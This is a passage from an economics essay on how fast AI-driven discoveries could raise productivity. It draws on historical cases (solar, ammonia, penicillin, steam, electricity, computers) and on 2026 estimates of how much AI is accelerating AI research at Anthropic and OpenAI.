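Those savings require large factories. In the solar equation, each doubling of a factory's output cuts the cost of labour, electricity and equipment per module by about 17 percent. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, about 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. Between 2001 and 2012, scale accounted for about 46 percent of the fall in cost and research for about 43 percent.

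Companies built these factories because they expected customers, and government subsidies created many of those customers. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market account for about 60 percent of the fall. This assumes that private companies did half of the research and that their research was as effective as public research. If private research had contributed nothing, the figure would still be about a third.

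The solar engineer Martin Green (2019) objects in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* that this method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Green's former student Shi Zhengrong founded the manufacturer Suntech in China in 2001. Even if a cost equation includes the growth in factory size, we can't use it to determine whether someone else would have built those larger factories.

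### How ammonia became an industry

Brian Potter's *The Origins of Efficiency* (2025) describes manufacturing as a series of steps that turn inputs into a product. A company can lower its costs by replacing a step with a better method, removing it, running it on a larger scale or finding cheaper inputs for it. It can also keep fewer half-finished goods waiting between steps and reduce the variation that leads to rejects and stoppages. Finding out which of these changes will work can take years of experiments, as the history of ammonia shows.

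Most nitrogen fertilizer is made from ammonia. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber and his colleague Robert Le Rossignol could make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at about 175 atmospheres and 550°C, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*. Their apparatus could produce roughly 2 kilograms a day. The German company BASF asked Carl Bosch, a chemist with experience in metallurgy, to turn their method into an industrial process.

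Bosch (1932) described the work in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*. The first problem was hydrogen, the largest part of the cost. Every known way of making it was too expensive or left it too impure, so the company developed a new process that started from coal and steam.

The second problem was the catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction without being used up. Haber's best one was osmium, but the world's supply was only a few kilograms. Alwin Mittasch, who ran the scientific laboratory, led a search for something cheaper. The company eventually carried out about 20,000 tests, and 24 test units ran day and night for years. The best results came from iron mixed with small amounts of other substances. Chemists could not properly explain why the mixtures worked until many years later.

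The third problem was the steel. The first two production tubes burst after 80 hours. Published research suggested that nitrogen was to blame, because it forms a brittle compound with iron, but chemical analysis found no nitrogen in the damaged metal. Bosch examined the steel under a microscope and discovered that hot hydrogen was removing the carbon that made it strong. By March 1911 he had a solution, a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong outer tube with small holes. Hydrogen that leaked through the lining could escape through the holes before it damaged the outer tube.

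BASF opened its first ammonia plant in September 1913, four years after Bosch took on the task, according to the company's *Fertilizer out of thin air*. Within about a year the plant was making tens of tonnes a day, at least ten thousand times as much as Haber's apparatus. Work to make it reliable continued. Early compressors ran for no more than half a day without stopping, and any stoppage disrupted the whole plant for hours. After years of redesign, much larger compressors ran for six months at a time.

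Better reasoning might have shortened those four years by saving many of the 20,000 tests, but in 1910 there was little theory or data from which to predict a good mixture. An AI that had read everything published about steel would probably have suspected nitrogen too. Today's chemists know far more about catalysts and metals, so an AI could now predict some of these problems. It would have the least evidence to work from when a process uses conditions that nobody has tried before, as Bosch's did.

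### How penicillin became cheap

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria around it, but he couldn't purify the substance responsible, penicillin. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley took up the problem at Oxford in 1939, growing the mould in bedpans and other improvised containers. In February 1941 they treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover, and the team extracted penicillin from his urine to use again, but the supply ran out after a few days and he died.

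That summer Florey and Heatley took the mould to a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Researchers there fed it corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of making cornstarch, which raised the yield about tenfold. They also looked for more productive moulds and in 1943 found one on a melon from Peoria. Other laboratories exposed its descendants to X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the best mutants.

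Meanwhile, companies learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of only on the surface of shallow dishes. They had to pump in sterile air and stir the tanks constantly without letting in other microbes. In March 1944 Pfizer opened a plant in Brooklyn with 14 tanks of about 28,000 litres each.

American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, about 6,800 billion in 1945 and around 133,000 billion in 1949. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than 10 cents in 1949. It fell more than 200-fold in six years, or by about a third each time annual output doubled.

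The cost of penicillin fell much faster than in the 21-year example. The US government bought the drug, helped pay for factories and got competing companies to share some of their results. A better strain of mould also helped, because it could produce many times as much in the same tank. Few products get both this kind of government support and such a large increase in yield.

The British and American governments also backed a more theoretical approach. More than 1,000 chemists tried to work out penicillin's structure and find a way to make it without the mould, which they hoped would be cheaper. Dorothy Hodgkin's team had established the structure by 1945, but it took until 1957 for John Sheehan to achieve the first complete synthesis that could be planned step by step. Manufacturers still make penicillin by growing mould in tanks. Better moulds and tanks lowered its price much more than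 knowing its structure did.

AI might have done more to shorten the delay before 1939. Fleming published his observation in 1929, and a system that searched the literature for possible treatments might have drawn attention to it years earlier. The Oxford team would then have faced its production problem earlier too.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Much of what makes a process cheap is tacit knowledge, know-how that people and organizations have but haven't put into words. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that nobody, including the people who work at Zeiss, fully knows how the company makes mirrors this smooth. Each employee has a different set of small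 tricks, and some don't realize they are using them.

Smith's evidence is that nobody has copied the mirrors. If a blueprint or a few former employees were enough, he argues, China would already have obtained the secret. This is only suggestive, because a competitor would also need very precise polishing and measuring machines and a customer willing to test its early mirrors. Smith's other example is the refining of rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate. Chinese companies have spent four decades learning to do it cheaply, and American and Japanese companies can't match their efficiency quickly.

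This kind of knowledge is hard to learn from text. An AI could read every patent on rare earths and still not know how an experienced operator responds when a tank behaves oddly.

Smith proposes collecting the missing data. A refinery could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. AI could then look for patterns, suggest many small changes and learn from the ones that worked. He imagines that any company could optimize any process five times faster than today. Companies that are behind could catch up sooner, although the leaders might then have less reason to innovate.

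Smith himself says the ability he describes would depend on handling large amounts of data quickly, not on raw intelligence. This is different from skill at mathematics, so progress in formal fields gives us little reason to expect it. The plant would still have to try each suggested change, and a bad one could spoil a batch.

If AI sped up only routine factory practice, it would affect a cause that accounts for 7 percent of the fall in solar costs and 2 percent of the fall in battery costs. The effect could be much larger if AI also sped up the experiments on pilot production lines that the solar and battery studies count as research.

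### What has AI achieved in production so far?

Smith offers no measurements, and most of those available cover a single process. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, compared how engineers and computer algorithms tuned a simulated process for etching a hole in a chip. Each test added to the cost. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms alone rarely did better, because they wasted tests on settings that an engineer would have ruled out. When the engineer did the early work and an algorithm did the fine-tuning, the cost fell by about half.

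This supports both sides of Smith's argument. The engineer had valuable experience that the algorithm lacked, but the algorithm was better at the small adjustments near the end. But these were older statistical methods, and today's AI models might need much less help at the start.

Results from real equipment are more modest. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the cooling company Trane reported that an AI controller cut cooling energy use by about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at another. These savings are worthwhile, but they affect only one part of a building's running costs.

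The best recent result comes from a project at Ginkgo Bioworks, where GPT-5 helped to lower the cost of making a protein by 40 percent in six rounds of experiments. If an industry's costs fall by 20 percent each time its cumulative output doubles, that output would have to grow almost fivefold to save as much. But the tests used very small samples, and a process can fail in new ways when it gets bigger, as Bosch's burst tubes showed.

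Adopting AI for production made American manufacturers less productive and less profitable in the short run, according to *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, which used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. The losses were largest at older companies. Among older factories, about a third of the loss came from abandoning established management practices, such as tracking production targets. The data predate today's language models, which may be easier to introduce. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than the others, though this comparison covers only companies that survived.

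## How long have past scientific advances taken to raise productivity?

Once a product is cheap and reliable, other companies still have to adopt it and learn to use it well. Economists have tried to measure the whole delay between a published result and higher productivity. Their two best-known estimates are about 20 years and about 7 years.

Adams (1990), in *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth*, compared the productivity of American manufacturing industries with the stock of scientific papers each could draw on. He gave more weight to fields whose scientists the industry employed, so chemistry papers counted for much more in plastics than in furniture. The papers matched productivity best with a lag of about 20 years, or about 30 when the knowledge came through other industries.

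Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed research executives at 76 large American companies. They said that without academic research from the previous 15 years, about 11 percent of the products their companies launched between 1975 and 1985 would have come at least a year later or not at all. An average of seven years passed between the academic finding and the launch. Larger companies took four to five months longer for each extra billion dollars of annual sales.

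The estimates differ partly because they cover different intervals. Mansfield measured the time from the last finding a product needed to when the product first went on sale. Adams measured the lag until productivity rises across a whole industry, which may take many more years of falling prices and growing sales.

Mansfield's 15-year limit also excludes the slowest cases. If every useful finding had a 5 percent chance each year of becoming a product, the true average wait would be 20 years, but the average among findings that succeeded within 15 years would be about 7. A survey with this cutoff could therefore produce Mansfield's figure even if the true average were as long as Adams's. The cutoff may matter less than this example suggests, because Mansfield cites an earlier study with no cutoff that found an average of 7.2 years.

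Adams's lag is also uncertain because scientific papers and productivity both rise fairly steadily, so several lags can fit the data almost equally well. An interruption in the trend would help to distinguish them. Scientists published less during the Second World War, and a 30-year lag would match that dip to the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. But oil prices also soared in that decade, which may have contributed to the slowdown.

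If these averages held for AI's results from 2026, the first products would appear around 2033 and industries would become more productive around 2046. But the averages don't show what causes the delay, which could be shorter if AI can remove some of the causes.

### Steam engines

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam engines and railways added to British labour productivity growth. The estimate combines the gain from more steam equipment per worker with the gain from cheaper steam power and rail transport. The first gain is calculated by multiplying the growth of steam equipment per worker by steam's share of national income. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year and engines earned 2.2 percent of national income, so the additional engine power added about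 0.09 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

Steam added only 0.01 percentage points to annual productivity growth up to 1800 and 0.02 points from then until 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50 and peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70, when railways accounted for about two thirds of it. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

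The main cause of the delay was cost. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Water remained cheaper for many users, and in 1830 it still supplied as much power as steam.

Steam engines that ran at higher pressure burned much less coal, and Arthur Woolf was building them for Cornish mines early in the nineteenth century. But textile mills didn't find them worthwhile until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Engineers put more effort into high pressure after 1850, when physicists explained why it saved fuel.

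Better reasoning might have helped here. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published much of the explanation in 1824, but it had little influence until the late 1840s. If mill owners had understood it in 1824, they might have asked for stronger boilers sooner, though someone would still have had to learn to make them.

### Electric motors

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, as the economic historian Paul David pointed out in a 1990 paper comparing the electric generator with the computer.

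In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried its motion to the machines below. Owners had to place machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, and the whole system had to run even when only one machine was in use. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

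The large gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and switch off the ones they didn't need. But this often required a new building. Electric motors didn't supply half of factory power until the 1920s. *The dynamo the computer and chatgpt* quotes David, who blamed the delay largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants".

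Knowing the best design wouldn't have removed this delay. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, half the old ones will still be running after 20 years.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew 0.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1919 and 5.3 percent a year in the following decade, according to Crafts (2001) in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*. He attributes 2.4 percentage points of the later figure to unit drive. Manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, so this added about 0.7 points to national growth. Electricity as a whole added 0.98 points, so about 70 percent of its contribution in the 1920s came from reorganizing factories around unit drive.

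The 2.4-point estimate comes from comparing industries. Those that adopted unit drive fastest also improved fastest, but good management might explain both, so the estimate could be too high.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for more than 30 years by then.

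Crafts thinks economists expected too much too soon. From 1974 to 1990, computers, software and telecommunications equipment earned only 3.3 percent of income, so even very rapid improvement in them could not do much for the whole economy. They still added 0.68 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, half of the total.

Productivity growth then rose from 1.54 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001. The contribution of information technology rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole acceleration. Well over a third of the 1996–2001 contribution came from the industry that made the equipment, whose productivity was growing very fast.

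Companies also needed time to reorganize. In a 2003 study of more than 500 large American companies, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity gains from computers were up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one year. They attributed the difference to the time companies took to redesign jobs and procedures around the computers.

The boost faded after about a decade. Productivity growth slowed in 27 of 32 rich countries after 2004, according to Syverson's talk *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022). The table compares the three technologies at their strongest.

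| Technology | Starting point | Strongest period | Points added to yearly growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | 0.38 | 81 years |
| Electricity, US | Edison's power station, 1882 | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 37 years |
| Computers, US | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 25 years |

The delay here runs from the starting point to the beginning of the strongest period. It seems to shrink with each technology, but this depends on the starting points chosen. Counting from 1951, when companies could buy a computer, gives a delay of 45 years for computers, longer than the delay given here for electricity. The delay for electricity becomes 88 years if we count from 1831, when Michael Faraday discovered how to generate a current with a magnet.

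The measured contributions of steam engines and computers are not fully comparable, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment raised the measured contribution of computers before 1995 by almost 0.2 percentage points.

### The productivity J-curve

The reorganization that a new technology requires may also distort productivity figures. Suppose a company has 100 workers, each making one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten workers are producing something valuable, but statisticians don't count a better way of working as output.

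If the redesign later allows 100 workers to make 115 units, official productivity rises by 28 percent. The company is only 15 percent more productive than at the start, and part of that gain is a return on the ten workers' earlier effort. On a graph, official productivity dips and then climbs steeply, roughly like a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) turned this idea into a model of the whole economy in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Official figures understate productivity growth while companies build up this uncounted investment, and overstate it later, when the investment pays off. They estimated the size of the investment from the stock market, where investors often value a company at much more than its buildings and equipment cost.

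After correcting for computer hardware and software, they found that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. If the gap had opened evenly over 40 years, true growth would have exceeded official growth by just under 0.4 percentage points a year. The correction is large, but it depends on share prices, which can stay too high for years.

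The J-curve is another reason not to conclude too much from the productivity figures for 2026. Companies may be putting a lot of effort into AI that will raise productivity later. But an investment that fails also begins with a dip, so a dip alone is not evidence that productivity will rise. American manufacturers' losses after adopting AI fit the J-curve, and so does the later growth of the early adopters that survived.

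### Quick cases

Some discoveries came into use quickly. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895 and published his results at the end of December. By February 1896, doctors in several countries were using X-rays to look for broken bones and bullets.

X-rays came into medical use quickly. Physicists already owned the equipment needed to make them, including vacuum tubes, high-voltage coils and photographic plates. Doctors could see at once whether a picture was useful, and no regulator had to approve the technique. But people didn't yet understand the danger, and Edison's assistant Clarence Dally died in 1904 after years of exposure. Routine use took longer. The historian Joel Howell found that the Pennsylvania Hospital bought an X-ray machine in 1897 but took many years to make it part of ordinary care.

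Nuclear fission went from discovery to a weapon in less than seven years. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first chemical evidence of it in December 1938, Enrico Fermi's team achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. It built several kinds of plant to separate uranium, and reactors to make plutonium as an alternative, before anyone knew which would work. Pursuing these methods at the same time was expensive, but it saved the years it would have taken to try them one by one.

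Nuclear fission took longer to reach civilian use than military use. The first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954, and nuclear power produced only about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 1973, 35 years after fission was discovered.

The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 were developed in 11 months, but they relied on research from the previous 30 years. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into mice and got their muscles to make the proteins it encoded. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to modify the molecule so that it caused less inflammation. Other groups spent years developing the fatty particles that carry it into cells. Work on MERS, a related disease, showed how to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize.

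In all three cases, as with the fast Fourier transform, someone badly wanted the result, and most of what people needed was ready when the last piece arrived. It is hard to know how many fields lack only an idea or a calculation that AI could supply, because people don't notice that everything else is ready until the last piece arrives.

An advance can also be put to use quickly without quickly producing economic growth. X-rays improved medical care, and the atomic bomb did not raise output per hour. Covid-19 vaccines probably helped economies recover, but mostly by restoring output lost during the pandemic.

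### Are the delays getting shorter?

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. In a 2010 paper, they found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

Part of this trend could come from the choice of technologies. A researcher working in 2010 could include an invention from 1985 only if it had already spread, so recent inventions that spread slowly are missing. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they first used new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. Countries may therefore start using a technology sooner but still wait decades for its full effect.

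People have adopted AI very quickly. In August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, about 39 percent of American adults under 65 said they used generative AI in a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The researchers estimate that the internet took two years from its mass-market launch to reach about 20 percent of people, and personal computers took three.

Most of these people needed no new equipment to use AI because they already had a phone or a computer. Companies took longer to adopt it, and in mid-2025 only about 9 percent told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Both figures have probably risen a good deal since then.

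The number of people who use a technology is a poor measure of how much it has changed their work. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user, just as a factory owner who installed electric lights in 1900 counted as a user of electricity. The factory's productivity didn't rise much until the owner also changed the machines and the building.

### Why don't new ideas spread further?

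American companies have roughly tripled their research spending since the late 1970s, but their productivity has not grown any faster. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued that this kind of gap arises because ideas are getting harder to find. As Goldschlag and Ozimek recount, Bloom's team estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

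In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked US Census Bureau company records to patents from 1977 to 2021. They measured whether companies still turned research into patents, and then whether patents were still associated with growth.

The link between research spending and patents and the link between patents and productivity both grew stronger from the late 1970s to the 2010s. In the late 1970s, a company that spent 10 percent more on research obtained about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it obtained about 4.8 percent more. If a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17.

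After accounting for each company's patents, size and age, Fort and colleagues found the weakness in the growth that companies had in common. This shared growth rose until the early 1990s and then declined. This may have happened because companies now learn less from one another's ideas, but the researchers didn't test this, and shared growth also includes the effects of recessions and everything else that affects all companies.

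Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest several possible explanations. The productivity gap between the leading companies and the rest has widened, and research by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates suggests that knowledge now spreads more slowly from the leaders to other companies. A slower-growing workforce has reduced the number of new businesses. Large companies may also use political connections to hold back competitors.

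Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and a successful company may file more of them because it is growing. The results also don't fully contradict Bloom's, because progress could still be getting harder if companies get more patents per dollar but each patent adds a smaller percentage to economic output.

If slow diffusion is the main problem, AI that generates more ideas would mostly help the companies that own or quickly adopt those ideas. National productivity would rise much less than the best companies' results suggested. AI could also help lagging companies catch up, for example by giving a small manufacturer advice that it couldn't afford from a consultant. But companies that were slow to adopt earlier technologies may be slow to adopt AI as well.

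### When the technology can do some of the adapting

Unlike electric motors and early computers, AI can increasingly do the work of reorganizing a business around a new technology. It can convert old records, write the software that connects a new system to existing ones, draw up a new factory layout and train the staff. Past lags include the many years people spent learning to do this work, so they probably overstate the delay for changes that companies can make on a computer.

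Companies spent part of the five to seven years that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for computers on programming and training, which AI could shorten. They also spent time deciding who would do which job, persuading employees to change their habits and finding out which changes worked. A company may need several months of ordinary business to learn whether a new procedure is better, even if AI proposed it quickly.

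Buildings and machines wear out slowly, but owners can choose to replace them early. Suppose a new factory costs $100 million and borrowing costs 8 percent a year. Leaving aside wear and tear, the owner gains by scrapping a working factory if the new one saves more than $8 million a year. If it would save only $5 million, the owner does better to wait until the old factory wears out. If AI makes new methods much better, it can shorten even the kind of delay that David described.

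This has a limit, because not every owner can rebuild at once. If they tried, builders and equipment makers would have long waiting lists, and prices would rise. American construction workers also produce less per hour than they did in 1970, by official figures, so cheap and rapid rebuilding would be a sharp break with the recent past.

Past lags are a better guide for some of AI's results than for others. A better scheduling program like AlphaEvolve's can spread as a software update, so a lag of 20 years looks far too long. A new battery material or a new way of making steel still needs factories, so the lag for electric motors is a more relevant comparison, although larger gains could shorten the wait.

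These histories can't give a precise forecast for either group. They cover only three technologies, all of which succeeded, with delays ranging from 25 to 81 years, and the starting dates are open to dispute. None of the three could help its users adapt as AI can. The case for a shorter delay is therefore reasonable, but evidence for it would have to come from companies that have reorganized around AI and seen output rise sooner than it did with computers.

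## Could AI that is good at mathematics speed up AI research, and through it everything else?

The fourth premise of the bottleneck argument is that the slow steps won't become much faster soon. One reply is that even if the theorems of 2026 have little practical use, the methods that made AI good at mathematics may also make it good at AI research. If that research produced much more capable AI, the new systems could work on experiments, factories and whatever else is still slow.

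### Patel's argument

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

The argument begins with mathematics, where a computer can check whether a result is correct. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord says AI shows little sign of asking good questions, and Patel replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway.

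AI research also has measures that a computer can calculate. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers then test it on text left out of its training and calculate its loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. An AI system can change the training recipe, run it and check whether the loss fell, without needing a person to judge the result.

Patel thinks this kind of problem-solving is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, and settling an obscure conjecture may add little of it. An AI company wants a better model and doesn't need to know why it works better, so thousands of small experiments could help even if none of them is deep. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2015 instead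 of 2017, since its main ingredient was already known.

If AI takes over AI research, Patel (2026) expects it to make as much progress in one year as there was between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-6, which came out about six years apart. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel explains why the resulting AI would be good at more than AI research. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images and much else. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those methods also spread to other tasks.

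To produce economic growth, the new systems must then design robots, run laboratories and organize factories. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes this as part of what people in San Francisco usually expect. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, imagining robots that build a house from materials found on the site, and other robots that build those robots.

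Cindy Wu, who read Patel's essay, objected that most of the work in AI research is defining measures that a model can't cheat on and collecting the data behind them. Patel replied that there are many such measures, for example how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but the data had improved mainly through filtering and the use of model-generated text, neither of which requires expertise outside machine learning.

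This is a reasonable answer for the first stage of training, which relies on text, but it doesn't help much with skills that nobody has recorded, such as running a rare-earth refinery. Patel concedes that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace a video editor. But the argument only requires AI to become very good at AI research first.

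### How much faster is AI research going?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. It tracked the company's models, including unreleased ones, on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

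The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, which would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

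Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling, and that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

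Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. Patel cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which puts the share at over 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The share doesn't measure how much faster the research gets done. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, the research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But Claude presumably also helps with work that people lead, which the share leaves out.

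OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the success rate may have risen partly because researchers learned what to delegate. If they moved on to harder tasks instead, the figures understate the improvement. Success also varies a great deal across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

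None of these figures measures research output directly. In September OpenAI had published another report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent use, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

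### AI research needs experiments too

AI research is close to a formal field, since computation alone can check most of its results. But checking a new training method means training a model with it, which takes far more computation than checking a proof. For a leading model, training takes weeks on many thousands of chips.

Researchers therefore try ideas on small models first, and what works there may fail on a large one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score was how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance by itself and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't transfer cleanly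 to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

AI can make computing power scarcer by removing other obstacles. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. The extra experiments need chips, and so do the AI agents, which cost the heaviest users at OpenAI as much as $23,000 a day.

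Inference Magazine guessed that AI companies use about 60 percent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and 10 percent for experiments. It called these numbers extremely rough, and they predate today's agents. It also argued that an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best people's isn't worth running, because it takes chips away from experiments. That seems too strong now that agents also save days of programming, but agents and experiments do compete for chips.

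### Can research labour replace computing power?

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could be consistent with progress only twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms let the same computing power do about 3 times as much. These factors multiply to about 11, which the paper rounds down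 to 10.

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute ln 3 / ln 11.25, or about 45 percent of this growth. If total growth doubles while computing power stays on its old path, the algorithms have to supply all of the increase, so they must improve

1 + 1/0.45 ≈ 3.2

times as fast as before. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 from slightly different assumptions, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

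New algorithms in turn come from research labour and experiments. Cotra combines the two as a geometric average with equal weights:

progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If experiments get no extra computing power, doubling the rate of progress takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Working faster also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so Cotra thinks AI may now have to make researchers about 10 times as productive to maintain the higher pace. That is close to the staff's estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and Cotra's figure depends on the formula.

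If we instead use Benjamin Jones's harmonic average with the same equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 is at or above that limit. So if METR's central estimate is right, either labour replaces experiments more easily than Jones's formula allows, or experiments matter less than Cotra assumes. But METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would require algorithms to improve only about 1.9 times as fast, which is below the limit. The evidence so far doesn't show which formula is better.

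Other evidence suggests that computing power matters more than labour. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted by Inference Magazine, guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the programme about five times as fast. In a formula like Cotra's, this implies exponents of about 0.7 for computing power and 0.3 for labour, so ten times as much labour would only double the rate of progress.

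As Whitfill and Wu's two estimates showed, computing power is much harder to replace if experiments have to grow along with the leading models. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could run only a quarter as many experiments at a fixed fraction of that size as it could the year before. How much AI can speed up its own development therefore depends heavily on how often small experiments give the right answer for large models. AI might help by predicting which results will carry over.

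Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be the best evidence on whether computing power will hold AI research back.

### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

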